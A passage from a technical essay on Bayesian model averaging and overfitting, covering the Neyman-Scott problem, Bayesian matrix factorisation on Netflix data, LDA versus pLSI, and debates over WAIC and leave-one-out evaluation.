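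With normal priors, no single unit matters in that limit. For people who expect a few units to matter a lot, Neal's 2022 talk describes using a Cauchy prior, whose heavy tails allow occasional very large weights. The prior's width must shrink in proportion to 1/m.

In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a general recommendation. They call a prior *predictively consistent* if the spread of predictions it implies before any data stays stable as the model becomes more complex. Using simulated data, they compared large models under such priors with smaller selected models in linear and logistic regression, stepwise choice of predictors, and curves of increasing flexibility. The large models typically predicted as well or better, and when they did worse, it was usually by a negligible amount.

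Riha and colleagues conclude that if a smaller model predicts better, the analyst should suspect the larger model's prior. The analyst can check that prior independently by simulating data from it and looking for absurd results. For example, with 26 standardised predictors and a prior standard deviation of 2.5 for each coefficient, the predicted grades would have a standard deviation of about 12.7, on a scale that goes up to 20. Without such a check, a defender of the Bayesian position could blame the prior for every failure, which would make the position impossible to refute.

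Narrowing the priors is not always right either. In a randomised trial, researchers may have good information about the treatment effect, and adding background variables to the model gives them no reason to expect a smaller effect. Riha and colleagues found that a prior that ties the treatment effect to the other coefficients can make predictions worse in such a case.

### Early tests on neural networks

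In the 1990s, many researchers controlled overfitting in neural networks by keeping them small. In the thesis *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal instead averaged over the parameters of large networks, testing this on several synthetic and real data sets. With priors designed to approach a limit as the network grows, large networks gave good results on small data sets. Neal took this as confirmation that a Bayesian need not match network size to the amount of data. The method was also effective at identifying the relevant inputs.

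Such results don't show how much of the benefit comes from averaging, because the priors also discourage large weights. A more informative test compares the averaged networks with fitted networks that are penalized for large weights.

*A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning* reports such a test on five real data sets, including house prices and the fuel consumption of cars, with training sets of 10 to 256 examples. The Bayesian networks had at least as many parameters as there were training examples, and the prior was scaled so that the size of the output did not depend on the number of units. The main non-Bayesian competitor used cross-validation to choose among up to 36 combinations of network size and penalty strength, then averaged ten networks fitted with the chosen combination.

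Rasmussen measured squared error relative to the variance of the test outcomes, and took the geometric mean over the tasks and training sizes. The Bayesian networks had a mean error of 0.283, and the cross-validated networks 0.339. A Gaussian process, the kind of model that Neal's networks become under normal priors as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, came close to the Bayesian networks with 0.304. No method did well on all five tasks, but the Bayesian networks were never far behind the best. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the Bayesian networks' priors let them learn how relevant each input was, while the cross-validated networks applied the same penalty strength to all weights.

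### What a fixed size costs when data are plentiful

An analyst who chooses a small model because data are scarce will have the wrong model when more data arrive. The least-squares example shows how much error this can cause. Fitting the last five of its ten coefficients removed 0.04 of squared bias and added 5/n of absorbed noise. Suppose these five coefficients come from a prior with variance 0.008 each, or 0.04 in total, and the data give an independent estimate of each with variance 1/n. The posterior mean then has an expected squared error of 0.04/(1 + 0.008n) for the five together.

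| Observations | Leave the five out | Fit them | Average over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.034 |
| 125 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

Averaging gives the lowest error in every row. With 20 observations, the posterior mean shrinks the estimates to about 14% of their size, so the model behaves almost as if the five coefficients were absent. With 2,000 observations, the estimates keep 94% of their size. The extra coefficients have more influence as the data grow, and the analyst never has to decide when to add them.

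The smaller model's error stays at 0.04 however much data the analyst collects, and Bayesian averaging cannot fix that if the five coefficients are missing from the model. The University of Edinburgh notes illustrate the problem by fitting a straight line to points that clearly follow a curve. Twelve lines drawn from the posterior nearly coincide. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the least bad line, and the analyst becomes confident about a model that is plainly wrong. Any model with a fixed number of parameters can run into this problem eventually, including the one with ten coefficients, which still has a squared bias of 0.01. Neal therefore advises starting with a model as large as the computer can handle.

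Large models can also be badly designed. The Edinburgh notes describe a curve built from a million bumps spread evenly between 0 and 1, each about a millionth wide. After 20 observations, the predictions are almost everywhere the same as before, because hardly any bumps lie near an observation. Such a model does not overfit, but it learns extremely slowly. The problem is the width of the bumps rather than their number, and a model with many broad bumps can predict reasonably well from a few points.

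Both sources allow exceptions in practice. The notes accept that sensible priors for models with many parameters can be hard to find, and that it is sometimes better to start with a model known to be too simple and switch to a complex one when there is plenty of data. Neal's tutorial advises using another approach if the analyst cannot make the flaws in the model and prior harmless. Although the Bayesian method does not need a validation set in theory, Neal's 2022 talk calls it prudent to hold out some data.

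## Latent variables: what changes when they are sampled

A polynomial with ten coefficients still has ten when more observations arrive, so with enough data even maximum likelihood estimates them well. In many other models, each new person, document or group adds its own unknowns but only a few observations that bear on them, so the number of observations per unknown stays small. Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, called such unknowns *incidental* and called parameters that affect indefinitely many observations *structural*. They showed that tuning the incidental parameters can leave the estimate of a structural one wrong however much data the analyst collects.

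### Two readings per object

Their example concerns an instrument that measures many different quantities a few times each. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of n objects twice on the same balance. Object i has an unknown weight μᵢ, and its two readings, xᵢ and yᵢ, are normally distributed around μᵢ with a variance σ² that is the same for every object. The aim is to estimate σ², which measures how imprecise the balance is. Apart from a constant, the log likelihood of the 2n readings is

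−2n log σ − (1/2σ²) Σ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)² + (yᵢ − μᵢ)²].

Whatever σ is, the best value of μᵢ is the average of the two readings, mᵢ = (xᵢ + yᵢ)/2. Each reading lies half of the difference dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ away from that average, so object i adds dᵢ²/2 to the sum of squares. The best σ² is the total sum of squares divided by the number of readings:

σ̂² = Σ dᵢ² / (4n).

The difference between two independent readings has variance 2σ², so dᵢ² averages 2σ² and the estimate tends to σ²/2. If the true variance is 4, the estimate from a million objects will be very close to 2.

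The least-squares formula for training error, σ²(1 − p/n), where p is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of observations, gives the same answer. With two readings per object, there are half as many fitted means as observations, so the factor in brackets is one half however many objects there are. With k readings per object, the factor is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.8 for five readings.

The error also makes predictions worse. Suppose the laboratory weighs each object a third time. The new reading differs from mᵢ because of its own noise, with variance σ², and the error in mᵢ, with variance σ²/2, so the total variance is 1.5σ². Maximum likelihood forecasts a third of that, σ²/2. Its logarithmic score is 0.65 per reading worse than the score of someone who knows the true weight and σ². Averaging over μᵢ with the correct σ² gives a score 0.20 worse.

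Dividing by 2n instead of 4n corrects this bias. Neyman and Scott acknowledged this but considered it beside the point, because the corrected figure is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate. The correction is also easy to find only because this problem is simple, and nobody has a formula for it in a model with thousands of interacting unknowns.

### Drawing the means instead of tuning them

We can also run a Gibbs sampler on the same data, with a flat prior on each μᵢ. The sampler alternates between drawing every μᵢ given the current variance and drawing a new variance given all the μᵢ. We write s² for the current variance to distinguish it from the true σ².

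Given s², the posterior for μᵢ is a normal distribution centred on mᵢ with variance s²/2, because mᵢ is the average of two readings. The sampler does not put μᵢ at mᵢ but at a random point nearby. The sum of squares for object i around that point is

dᵢ²/2 + 2(μᵢ − mᵢ)².

The first term averages σ², as before. The second averages 2 × s²/2 = s², and it is zero when the analyst tunes μᵢ. Dividing by the two readings gives an average squared residual of (σ² + s²)/2. When n is large, the posterior for the variance given the μᵢ is concentrated very close to that average, so the next value of s² is (σ² + s²)/2. The sampler settles where the value no longer changes:

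s² = (σ² + s²)/2, which gives s² = σ².

If the true variance is 4 and the sampler starts from the tuned estimate of 2, its values for the variance go 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4. They rise because the random spread of the drawn means restores the half of the variance that tuning the means leaves out.

Each drawn μᵢ is a worse estimate of the object's weight than mᵢ. Its error variance is σ², the same as that of a single reading, whereas that of mᵢ is σ²/2. Sampling still helps because the variance is no longer estimated from residuals around points chosen to make those residuals small. *RKL* (2017), a paper on estimators for this problem, points out that the posterior for σ² converges as objects accumulate, while the posterior for each μᵢ stays wide.

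One can reach the same result without random draws, by integrating the likelihood over each μᵢ. For one object this gives

(1/(2σ√π)) exp(−dᵢ²/(4σ²)).

Integrating over μᵢ changes the two readings' factor of 1/σ² to 1/σ, because the range of plausible values of μᵢ has a width proportional to σ, and the integral multiplies by that width. Maximising over μᵢ leaves this width out. The averaged likelihood of all n objects is highest at σ² = Σ dᵢ²/(2n), which tends to the true variance. So tuning σ gives the right answer here, provided that the means have been averaged over first.

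The *adjusted profile likelihood* is a related remedy that needs no prior. It maximises over the means and then multiplies by a term based on how sharply the likelihood peaks in them. In this problem that term contributes a factor proportional to σ for each object, as the integral does. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Bayesian variance estimation in the Gaussian sequence model with partial information*, confirm that the adjustment removes the bias in an equivalent model. The correction comes from allowing for the uncertainty in the incidental unknowns, and a posterior is one way to do this.

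### Priors that bring the error back

*The Neyman-Scott 'Paradox'* (2016), a short note that works through the example for pairs, concludes that one can ignore the prior on σ² when there are many measurements. This holds if the prior stays the same as the data grow, but not if it changes with the number of objects, as the prior from one well-known rule does.

The rule comes from Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a default prior that gives equivalent results whether the analyst works with σ, σ² or any other version of the parameter. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. In this problem each mean contributes a factor of 1/σ and the standard deviation σ contributes one more, so the prior on σ is proportional to

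σ^−(n+1).

Each object's factor of 1/σ cancels the factor of σ from integrating over its mean. The posterior for σ² then concentrates around half the true value, as if the means had not been averaged over. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives the exact posterior means. With 100 pairs, the posterior mean of σ² is 0.505 S under Jeffreys' rule and 1.02 S under a prior on σ² proportional to 1/σ², where S is the unbiased estimate Σ dᵢ²/(2n).

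The error comes from the factor σ^−n in the prior, which has the same form as the likelihood of n extra readings that agree exactly with their means. The Gibbs sampler therefore divides the same sum of squares by 3n instead of 2n, and settles where s² = (σ² + s²)/3, which gives s² = σ²/2. The spread of the drawn means still adds to the sum of squares, but the n extra readings cancel its effect. Ghosh notes that Jeffreys himself recommended other priors for models with both a mean and a variance.

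The flat prior on each μᵢ is not a proper probability distribution, because its total area is infinite. A proper prior, such as a normal distribution of fixed width, looks more natural but can also fail. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber proved that for any fixed proper prior that draws the means independently, there are true variances and sets of means for which the posterior, as n grows, puts all its weight more than 50% away from the true variance. This holds even for heavy-tailed priors.

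Their formulas for normal priors show why. Each pair of readings gives two independent pieces of information, a difference with mean zero and a sum whose mean depends on μᵢ. After dividing by √2, each has noise variance σ². Suppose σ² is 1 and the prior gives the rescaled means a variance of 1. If the true rescaled means have an average square of 10, the sums vary much more than the prior allows. The only other source of variation in the model is the noise, so the estimate of σ² rises to about 4.6. If all the true means are zero, the sums vary too little, and the estimate falls to about 0.83. The estimate is right only when the prior variance matches the average squared rescaled mean.

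That does not contradict Aitchison's theorem, which applies to means drawn from the prior. But it shows that even a vast amount of data may not reduce the effect of a wrong prior on unknowns whose number grows with the data.

Treating the prior variance as an unknown too fixes this. When Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber gave it its own prior, the posterior for σ² converged to the true value. The sums then determine how widely the means are spread, and the differences determine the noise. They found this surprising because the true means need not be related, yet a prior that connects them works where independent priors fail. The jar of coins example also used shared hyperparameters learned from all the coins.

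### Gibbs sampling for film ratings

Models with an unknown vector for every person have the same components on a larger scale. A film service has many users, each of whom has rated a small part of the catalogue, and it needs to predict the missing ratings. *Matrix factorisation* gives each user i a list of D numbers, Uᵢ, and each film j a list of the same length, Vⱼ. The predicted rating is the sum of the products of matching entries, UᵢᵀVⱼ. One entry might separate lovers of action films from lovers of romances, though nobody labels the entries in advance. Actual ratings differ from the prediction by normally distributed noise with variance 1/α.

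Mnih and Salakhutdinov (2007), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, put normal priors on the vectors and found the MAP estimate, which penalises large entries as ridge regression does. A year later, Salakhutdinov and Mnih (2008), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, kept almost the same model but sampled the vectors. They also sampled the hyperparameters, which are the mean vector μ and the precision matrix Λ of the prior for users, and the corresponding pair for films. (Precision is the inverse of variance.) The sampler works as follows:

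1. Start with the MAP estimates of all the vectors.
2. Draw μ and Λ for users given the current user vectors, and do the same for films.
3. Draw a new vector for every user, given the film vectors, that user's ratings and the prior.
4. Draw a new vector for every film in the same way, given the new user vectors.
5. Record the predictions that the current vectors make, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is a small regression for each user, with the film vectors as inputs and the ratings as outcomes. For a possible vector u, the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood is

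−½ (u − μ)ᵀΛ(u − μ) − ½ α Σ (Rᵢⱼ − uᵀVⱼ)²,

where Rᵢⱼ is the user's rating of film j and the sum includes only the films the user has rated. This is quadratic in u, so the conditional distribution is normal. Collecting the terms in which u appears twice gives its precision, and the terms in which u appears once give its mean:

precision: Pᵢ = Λ + α Σ VⱼVⱼᵀ

mean: Pᵢ⁻¹ (Λμ + α Σ RᵢⱼVⱼ).

Each rating adds to the precision, so the draws for a user with few ratings are widely spread. In the simplest case, each user and each film has one number, the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and α = 2, the value that Salakhutdinov and Mnih used. If every film has the value 0.5, each rating adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the precision. Ratings are measured in stars above the film's average, so a value of 2 would perfectly fit a user who always gives one star above average.

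| Ratings by this user | Precision | Mean of the draws | Standard deviation of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| 660 | 331 | 1.99 | 0.055 |

When each user is represented by a vector of 30 numbers, four ratings can restrict that vector in at most four directions. In the remaining 26 or more, the draws are as widely spread as the prior. Salakhutdinov and Mnih plotted the predictions from successive draws for users with 4, 23, 319 and 660 ratings, and the predictions varied far more for the user with 4 ratings than for the user with 660.

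This spread affects the film vectors as the spread of the drawn means affected σ². Suppose the draws of a user's vector have mean m and covariance C. Averaged over the draws, the squared error of a rating is

(R − mᵀV)² + VᵀCV.

The last term acts as a penalty on the film's vector V, and it is large when the user's vector is uncertain. Four ratings from one user therefore influence the film vectors less than they would if the analyst fixed the user's vector at its best value. The strength of the penalty follows from how many films the user has rated and which ones, so nobody has to set it by hand.

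A single draw would be a poor basis for predictions because it includes random variation unrelated to the user. Suppose the posterior variance of a predicted rating is v. If the posterior is right, the true value is like one more draw from it, so a single draw has an expected squared error of 2v. The average of K independent draws has an expected squared error of v(1 + 1/K), which is 1.1v for ten draws and 1.01v for a hundred. Successive Gibbs draws resemble each other, so it takes more of them to reach the same accuracy. Salakhutdinov and Mnih found that accuracy stopped improving noticeably after a few hundred draws.

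The analyst should average the predicted ratings rather than the vectors. Reversing the sign of the same entry in every user's and every film's vector leaves all predicted ratings unchanged, and the two versions are equally probable under this model. The vectors therefore average to zero over the whole posterior, which makes the average vectors useless for predicting ratings.

### The 2008 Netflix experiment

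Salakhutdinov and Mnih tested the method on data Netflix had released for a public competition. The data contained 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users, on a scale of one to five stars. Netflix kept back about 2.8 million more ratings and scored submitted predictions on an undisclosed half of them. The score was the root mean squared error, in stars, so lower is better. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514.

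| Dimensions (D) | Unknowns in the vectors | Test error, MAP | Test error, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 million | 0.9188 | 0.9029 |
| 40 | 20 million | 0.9170 | 0.9002 |
| 60 | 30 million | 0.9185 | 0.8989 |
| 150 | 75 million | 0.9211 | 0.8965 |
| 300 | 149 million | 0.9265 | 0.8954 |

The MAP model did best with 40 dimensions and then got worse, predicting less well with 300 dimensions than with 30. The sampled model's error fell with each increase in dimensions, even when the model had more unknowns than there were ratings, though the last doubling reduced it by only 0.0011. Salakhutdinov and Mnih concluded that, with a Bayesian approach, a model's complexity need not be limited to suit the number of observations. Neal had made the same claim about neural networks, and this experiment tested it on a data set of a very different size.

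Without any penalty, 30-dimensional vectors fitted by least squares did worse still, reaching an error of about 0.928 on a separate validation set and beginning to overfit heavily after roughly ten passes through the data. The penalised fit had an error of 0.9174 and the sampled model 0.8994. Most of the sampled model's advantage over optimised vectors came from users with few ratings. For users with many ratings, it predicted about as well as a MAP model, as the narrow draws in the example above would suggest.

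The table does not isolate the effect of averaging over the vectors, because the sampled model also learned a full mean and precision matrix for its priors, whereas the fitted model had one penalty strength for users and another for films. Salakhutdinov and Mnih chose those strengths on the validation set, but each trial meant training the whole model again, and they report that the search took a great deal of computation for the larger models. Later reruns with better-tuned baselines are relevant to how much of the gap would remain. A simpler Bayesian version, which put priors only on the two precisions, also clearly beat the MAP models, though by less, which is some evidence that the difference in priors does not explain the whole gap.

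Sampling was also slow. On a single processor core, one round of draws took 12.9 minutes with 30 dimensions and 220 minutes with 300 dimensions, so 300 rounds of the largest model would have taken about 46 days. The user vectors are independent of each other given the film vectors, so many cores can share the work of drawing them.

### Topic models with and without a parameter for each document

The same choice arises when modeling text. A *topic* is a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary. Each document mixes several topics in its own proportions, so an article about funding an opera house might draw most of its words from a topic about the arts and the rest from one about budgets. Let there be k topics, V words in the vocabulary and M documents.

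*Probabilistic latent semantic indexing* (pLSI), which Thomas Hofmann introduced in 1999, treats each document's topic proportions as parameters and tunes them along with the topics. With k topics, a vocabulary of V words and M documents, the model has kV parameters for the topics and kM for the documents, so each new document adds k more.

In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (LDA), Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) proposed treating each document's proportions as latent variables drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution from two proportions to k. The model's parameters are the kV numbers for the topics and the k hyperparameters of the Dirichlet distribution, so for a given vocabulary their count does not depend on M. Each document still has as many unknowns as before, but the analyst averages over them.

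Suppose a document has three words and two possible topics, and all three words clearly belong to topic A. Tuning sets the topic proportions to 1 for A and 0 for B, so any later word that occurs only in topic B has probability zero. Averaging over the proportions with a uniform prior gives the rule of succession again, 4/5 for topic A and 1/5 for topic B. Collecting more documents does not help the tuned version, because each document has its own proportions and only a few words to estimate them from.

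Blei and colleagues trained both models on 90% of 16,333 news agency articles with a vocabulary of 23,075 words, and tested them on the rest. They measured *perplexity*, the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to each word of the test documents. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would score at most 23,075.

| Topics | Parameters, pLSI | Parameters, LDA | Test perplexity, pLSI |
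|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76,000 | 46,000 | 7,052 |
| 10 | 378,000 | 231,000 | 63,800 |
| 50 | 1.9 million | 1.2 million | 5.0 million |
| 100 | 3.8 million | 2.3 million | 17.2 million |
| 200 | 7.6 million | 4.6 million | 13.1 million |

With ten topics, pLSI was already worse than uniform guessing. These figures overstate the harm done by tuning the proportions, because pLSI has no distribution over a new document's proportions. To score a new document, Blei and colleagues had to assume that it shared the proportions of one of the training documents. With many topics, each training document has proportions close to zero for most of them, so a single word that is improbable under the remaining topics is enough to make the score very poor.

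Hofmann's alternative, "folding in", refits the proportions to each new document before scoring it. Blei and colleagues point out that this favours pLSI, because it fits k − 1 parameters to the test data. LDA still had lower perplexity throughout, both on the news articles and on 5,225 abstracts about the nematode worm *C. elegans*. It also better predicted which film a user would like next, in a test that treated users as documents and films as words.

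Blei and colleagues did not use random draws. They approximated each document's posterior with a simpler distribution that a computer can find by optimisation. A Gibbs sampler for the same model came soon afterwards. It visits each word in turn, removes it from the counts and draws a new topic for it. As Asuncion, Welling and colleagues (2009), in *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models*, set it out, the probability of drawing topic t for word w in document d is proportional to

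(N_wt + η)/(N_t + Vη) × (N_td + α).

Here N_wt is the number of times word w is currently assigned to topic t in the whole collection, N_t is the number of words assigned to topic t, and N_td is the number of those words in document d. The hyperparameters α and η act like imaginary words added to the counts. The corresponding step in pLSI multiplies the raw counts, so once a topic's count in a document reaches zero, it stays there. With α above zero, the topic can come back. Asuncion and colleagues also found that much of the difference between algorithms for LDA comes from how analysts set α and η.

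The 2003 experiments tuned the topics and averaged only over the documents' proportions, as Asuncion and colleagues note. The same division worked for the balance, where one could safely tune σ after averaging over the weights. It was not entirely safe for text, because a topic has a separate probability for every word in the vocabulary, and most words are rare. Maximum likelihood gives probability zero to any word that the training documents lack, so one such word in a new document gives the whole document probability zero. Blei and colleagues therefore also described a version that puts a Dirichlet prior on the topics and averages over them too.

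## The view that Bayesian models overfit too

The experiments on film ratings and news articles scored every model on data it had not been fitted to. An analyst who believes that averaging rules out overfitting might instead score a Bayesian model on the same data it was fitted to. Yuling Yao warns against this in the blog post *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit*, arguing that every Bayesian model gives an observation a higher probability when it has been fitted to that observation than when the observation is left out.

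### Arithmetic and harmonic means

Suppose the observations are independent given θ, as coin flips are. Pick one observation, yᵢ, and let L(θ) be its probability given θ. Write E for an average over the posterior from all the data. The model then gives yᵢ the probability

p(yᵢ | all data) = E[L],

which is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of L.

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each observation, so dividing it by L(θ) removes yᵢ. Dividing by E[1/L] as well brings the total area back to 1:

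p(θ | other data) = p(θ | all data) / (L(θ) × E[1/L]).

To get the probability of yᵢ given the other data, multiply this by L(θ) and integrate over θ. L(θ) cancels, and the posterior integrates to 1, which leaves

p(yᵢ | other data) = 1 / E[1/L].

This is the harmonic mean of L, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean. The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean is E[L] × E[1/L]. If a and b are the values of L for two independent draws from the posterior, this ratio is the average of a/b. It is also the average of b/a, because the draws are interchangeable, so it is the average of (a/b + b/a)/2. That quantity is at least 1, and equals 1 only if a = b, so the two means are equal only if L is the same across the whole posterior.

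For example, suppose a coin lands heads once and tails once, and the prior on the probability of heads, θ, is uniform. The posterior is 6θ(1 − θ). For the head, L is θ, and its arithmetic mean is 1/2. The average of 1/θ is the integral of 6(1 − θ), which is 3, so the harmonic mean is 1/3. This matches the rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of 1/3 after a single tail. The tail has the same two probabilities by symmetry. Maximum likelihood fitted to both tosses also gives each a probability of 1/2, but fitted to the tail alone it gives heads a probability of zero.

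### What the guarantee covers

The proof does not depend on the prior or on whether the model is right. It has a few trivial exceptions, such as a model with no unknown parameters, or an observation whose input is zero in a regression through the origin, since its probability is the same for any slope.

The guarantee is about leaving out an observation, which is not quite the same as predicting a new one. After one head and one tail, the averaged forecast for a third toss is 1/2. Its expected error is log 2, or 0.69, whatever the coin's bias. The error on the two old tosses is the same, so the generalisation gap for this data set is zero. Leaving out each toss in turn gives a larger error of log 3, or 1.10, because each forecast is then based on one toss instead of two.

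Yao also claims that maximum likelihood has a larger gap than averaging at every point, which is not true in general. Suppose three observations have the values −1, 0 and 1, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the prior on the mean is flat. Without the middle observation, the fitted mean is still 0, so maximum likelihood gives that observation a density of 0.399 either way. The averaged forecast gives it 0.345 when the observation is included and 0.326 when it is left out, because two observations leave more uncertainty about the mean than three. Yao's argument assumes that the left-out score of maximum likelihood is the lowest likelihood any parameter value gives the point. Refitting does give that score in the coin model, but not in this example.

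The gap between a Bayesian model's score on the data it was fitted to and its leave-one-out score varies a great deal. In *Locking and Quacking*, Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 observations with a weak signal and fitted Bayesian regressions with 1 to 100 predictors, deliberately giving every coefficient a wide prior. The gap in log score grew with the number of predictors. It stayed small when they used the Hyvärinen score, which depends on the slope and curvature of the log density at each observation but not on its height.

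### Does averaging halve the gap?

One reply to Yao is that any method that learns from data has a gap between its error on that data and its error on new data, and that averaging halves this gap. The simplest case is a single observation y of an unknown mean, with noise of variance 1 and a flat prior. The fitted mean is y itself, so its squared error is 0 on the old observation and 2 on average on a new one, a gap of 2. A value drawn from the posterior differs from y by a random amount with variance 1, so its expected squared error on the old observation is 1. Subtracting this from the fitted mean's expected error of 2 on a new observation gives a gap of 1.

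However, this comparison uses a random draw to predict the old observation but the fitted mean to predict the new one. A random draw has an expected squared error of 3 on a new observation, so its gap is 2, the same as the fitted mean's.

The log score allows a more careful test. The table gives the expected total error for ten observations under the same model, omitting a constant shared by every row. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) derive the results for the first two rows in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*.

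| Forecast | Error on the ten old observations | Error on ten new observations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted mean | 4.50 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| Posterior predictive distribution | 4.57 | 5.48 | 0.91 |
| Single posterior draws, log scores averaged | 5.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Single draws for old data, posterior predictive for new | 5.00 | 5.48 | 0.48 |

The gap is close to 1 in the first three rows, each of which uses one method throughout. It falls to about half only in the last row, which mixes two methods. The gap of the posterior predictive distribution is exactly n/(n + 1) for n observations. Averaging therefore halves the gap with one observation, but with 100 observations the gap is 0.99.

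*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) proves that, for large samples, the gap between error on the fitted data and error on new data is the same, to leading order, for the posterior predictive distribution and for single posterior draws. This holds even if no parameter value describes the process that produced the data. The proof assumes that one parameter value predicts best and that the expected error rises in every direction around it. If the model is right, the total gap is one unit per parameter, as in Akaike's criterion. Scoring the fitted data with single draws and the new data with the posterior predictive distribution gives exactly half the gap in every case the theorem covers.

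So the factor of two depends mostly on the choice of score. The error on new data is what matters for prediction, and averaging reduces this error only a little when there are ten observations per parameter, as Aitchison's result implied.

### The effective number of parameters

If each freely fitted parameter adds about one unit to the total gap, an analyst can turn this around and use the gap to count parameters. Statisticians call the result the *effective number of parameters*. Gelman and colleagues explain that a parameter counts as 1 if the data alone determine it, as 0 if the prior does, and as something in between if both contribute. For a normal mean with a normal prior that carries as much information as m observations, a common definition gives

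n / (m + n).

This is the same as the shrinkage factor c in the gene example. The 500 gene effects each had a factor of 0.09, so together they count as about 45 parameters.

The effective number of parameters can also depend on the data. Suppose an analyst knows only that a mean is positive. If the observations average close to zero, this constraint supplies about half of the information, and the effective number is about 1/2. If they average far above zero, the constraint hardly matters, and the effective number is about 1.

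One way to estimate the number uses the posterior draws the analyst already has. For each observation, compute the logarithm of L for every draw, and let μ be the mean and v the variance of these logarithms. If they are roughly normally distributed, then

log of the arithmetic mean ≈ μ + v/2

log of the harmonic mean ≈ μ − v/2.

The difference is v, so the sum of v over all observations estimates the total difference. The factor of two arises because the average log density μ lies halfway between the two. For the head in the coin example, v is 0.36, while the true difference is log(3/2), or about 0.41.

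Watanabe's *widely applicable information criterion*, or WAIC, is the log score on the data minus the sum of the v's. Many analysts then multiply by −2, as in Akaike's criterion. Unlike Akaike's criterion, WAIC evaluates the averaged forecast that a Bayesian would use, and it accounts for the prior.

Gelman and colleagues tried WAIC on a model that predicts the incumbent party's vote share in 15 US presidential elections from income growth. The model has three parameters: an intercept, a slope and the size of the noise. Its log score on the data was −40.9, and subtracting the sum of the v's, 2.7, gives a WAIC estimate of −43.6. Refitting the model 15 times, leaving out one election each time, gave −43.8. The effective number of parameters was therefore 2.7 by WAIC and 2.9 by refitting, close to the actual three.

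WAIC can fail when the prior is weak or a few observations have a strong influence. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, found WAIC unreliable if v, the posterior variance of an observation's log-likelihood, exceeds 0.4 for any observation. WAIC then tends to underestimate the gap between the model's fit to the observed data and its accuracy on new data, so the model looks better than it is.

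### Leaving out observations without refitting

The harmonic mean formula estimates leave-one-out scores using only draws from the posterior based on all the data, as Gelfand, Dey and Chang pointed out in 1992. But a harmonic mean depends heavily on the smallest values. If one draw in a thousand gives an observation a tiny probability, that draw can dominate the result, and a second run may give a very different answer.

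This happens even with one head and one tail. The formula averages 1/θ over draws from 6θ(1 − θ). That average is 3, but the average of 1/θ² is infinite, so the estimate has infinite variance. The estimate still approaches the right answer as the number of draws grows, but an occasional draw close to zero can make it very inaccurate.

Vehtari and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting a smooth curve, a generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest values of 1/L and replacing those values with smoothed ones. The curve's shape parameter, k, is larger when extreme values are more common. They recommend refitting the model without an observation if its k exceeds 0.7, or using ten-fold cross-validation if there are many such observations.

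More than a decade later, this threshold has held up. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran several methods 100 times on each of 37 combinations of models and data sets. They conclude that one can trust the smoothed estimate only when k is below 0.7 for every observation. They also found that refitting the model for each left-out observation, which many analysts treat as exact, can give wrong answers. This can happen when the left-out observation is an outlier, because very few draws from the posterior without it may give it a noticeable probability. They propose estimating the likely error of the total score from the same draws and distrusting the score if that error is too large.

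### A gap needs a point of comparison

Yao's inequality has another form that makes it less surprising. Before the model learns from an observation, let q be the probability it gives to that observation and s² the variance of L over the posterior at that stage. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior density by L/q, so the probability afterwards is

q + s²/q.

For the head in the coin example, q is 1/3 and s² is 1/18, so the formula gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The increase, s²/q, is how much seeing the head raised the model's probability of another head. A model that never changed its forecast would have no gap, but it would also learn nothing from the data.

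Critics of Yao's wording object that the ideal amount of fitting is more than zero, so one cannot say that a method overfits without naming an alternative that would do better, such as a smaller model, a narrower prior, or a weaker update that raises the likelihood to a power below one.

Gelman and colleagues give an example in which two models can be compared, using data from eight schools that each tested a coaching programme for an exam. One model assumes that the programme had the same effect in every school, so it has one parameter. The other, a hierarchical model, gives each school its own effect, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the model also learns.

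| Model | Log score on the data | Leave-one-out log score | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect everywhere | −29.9 | −30.4 | 0.5 |
| Hierarchical | −29.6 | −31.4 | 1.8 |

Both models inevitably have a gap. But the hierarchical model, although it averages over all its unknowns, also does worse than the simpler one on schools left out of the fit, which is overfitting in the stronger sense. The evidence is weak, because a difference of one unit from eight schools could easily be chance. Gelman and colleagues still prefer the hierarchical model because they do not believe the effects are identical. They suggest a more informative prior on the spread of the effects, because their flat prior allows implausibly large values.

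In a postscript, Yao limits the claim to the generalisation gap and accepts that the Bayesian forecast is optimal on average when the model is correct. Even then, the forecast's error on the old data understates its error on new data, which Yao calls a problem of evaluating the model, not of designing it.

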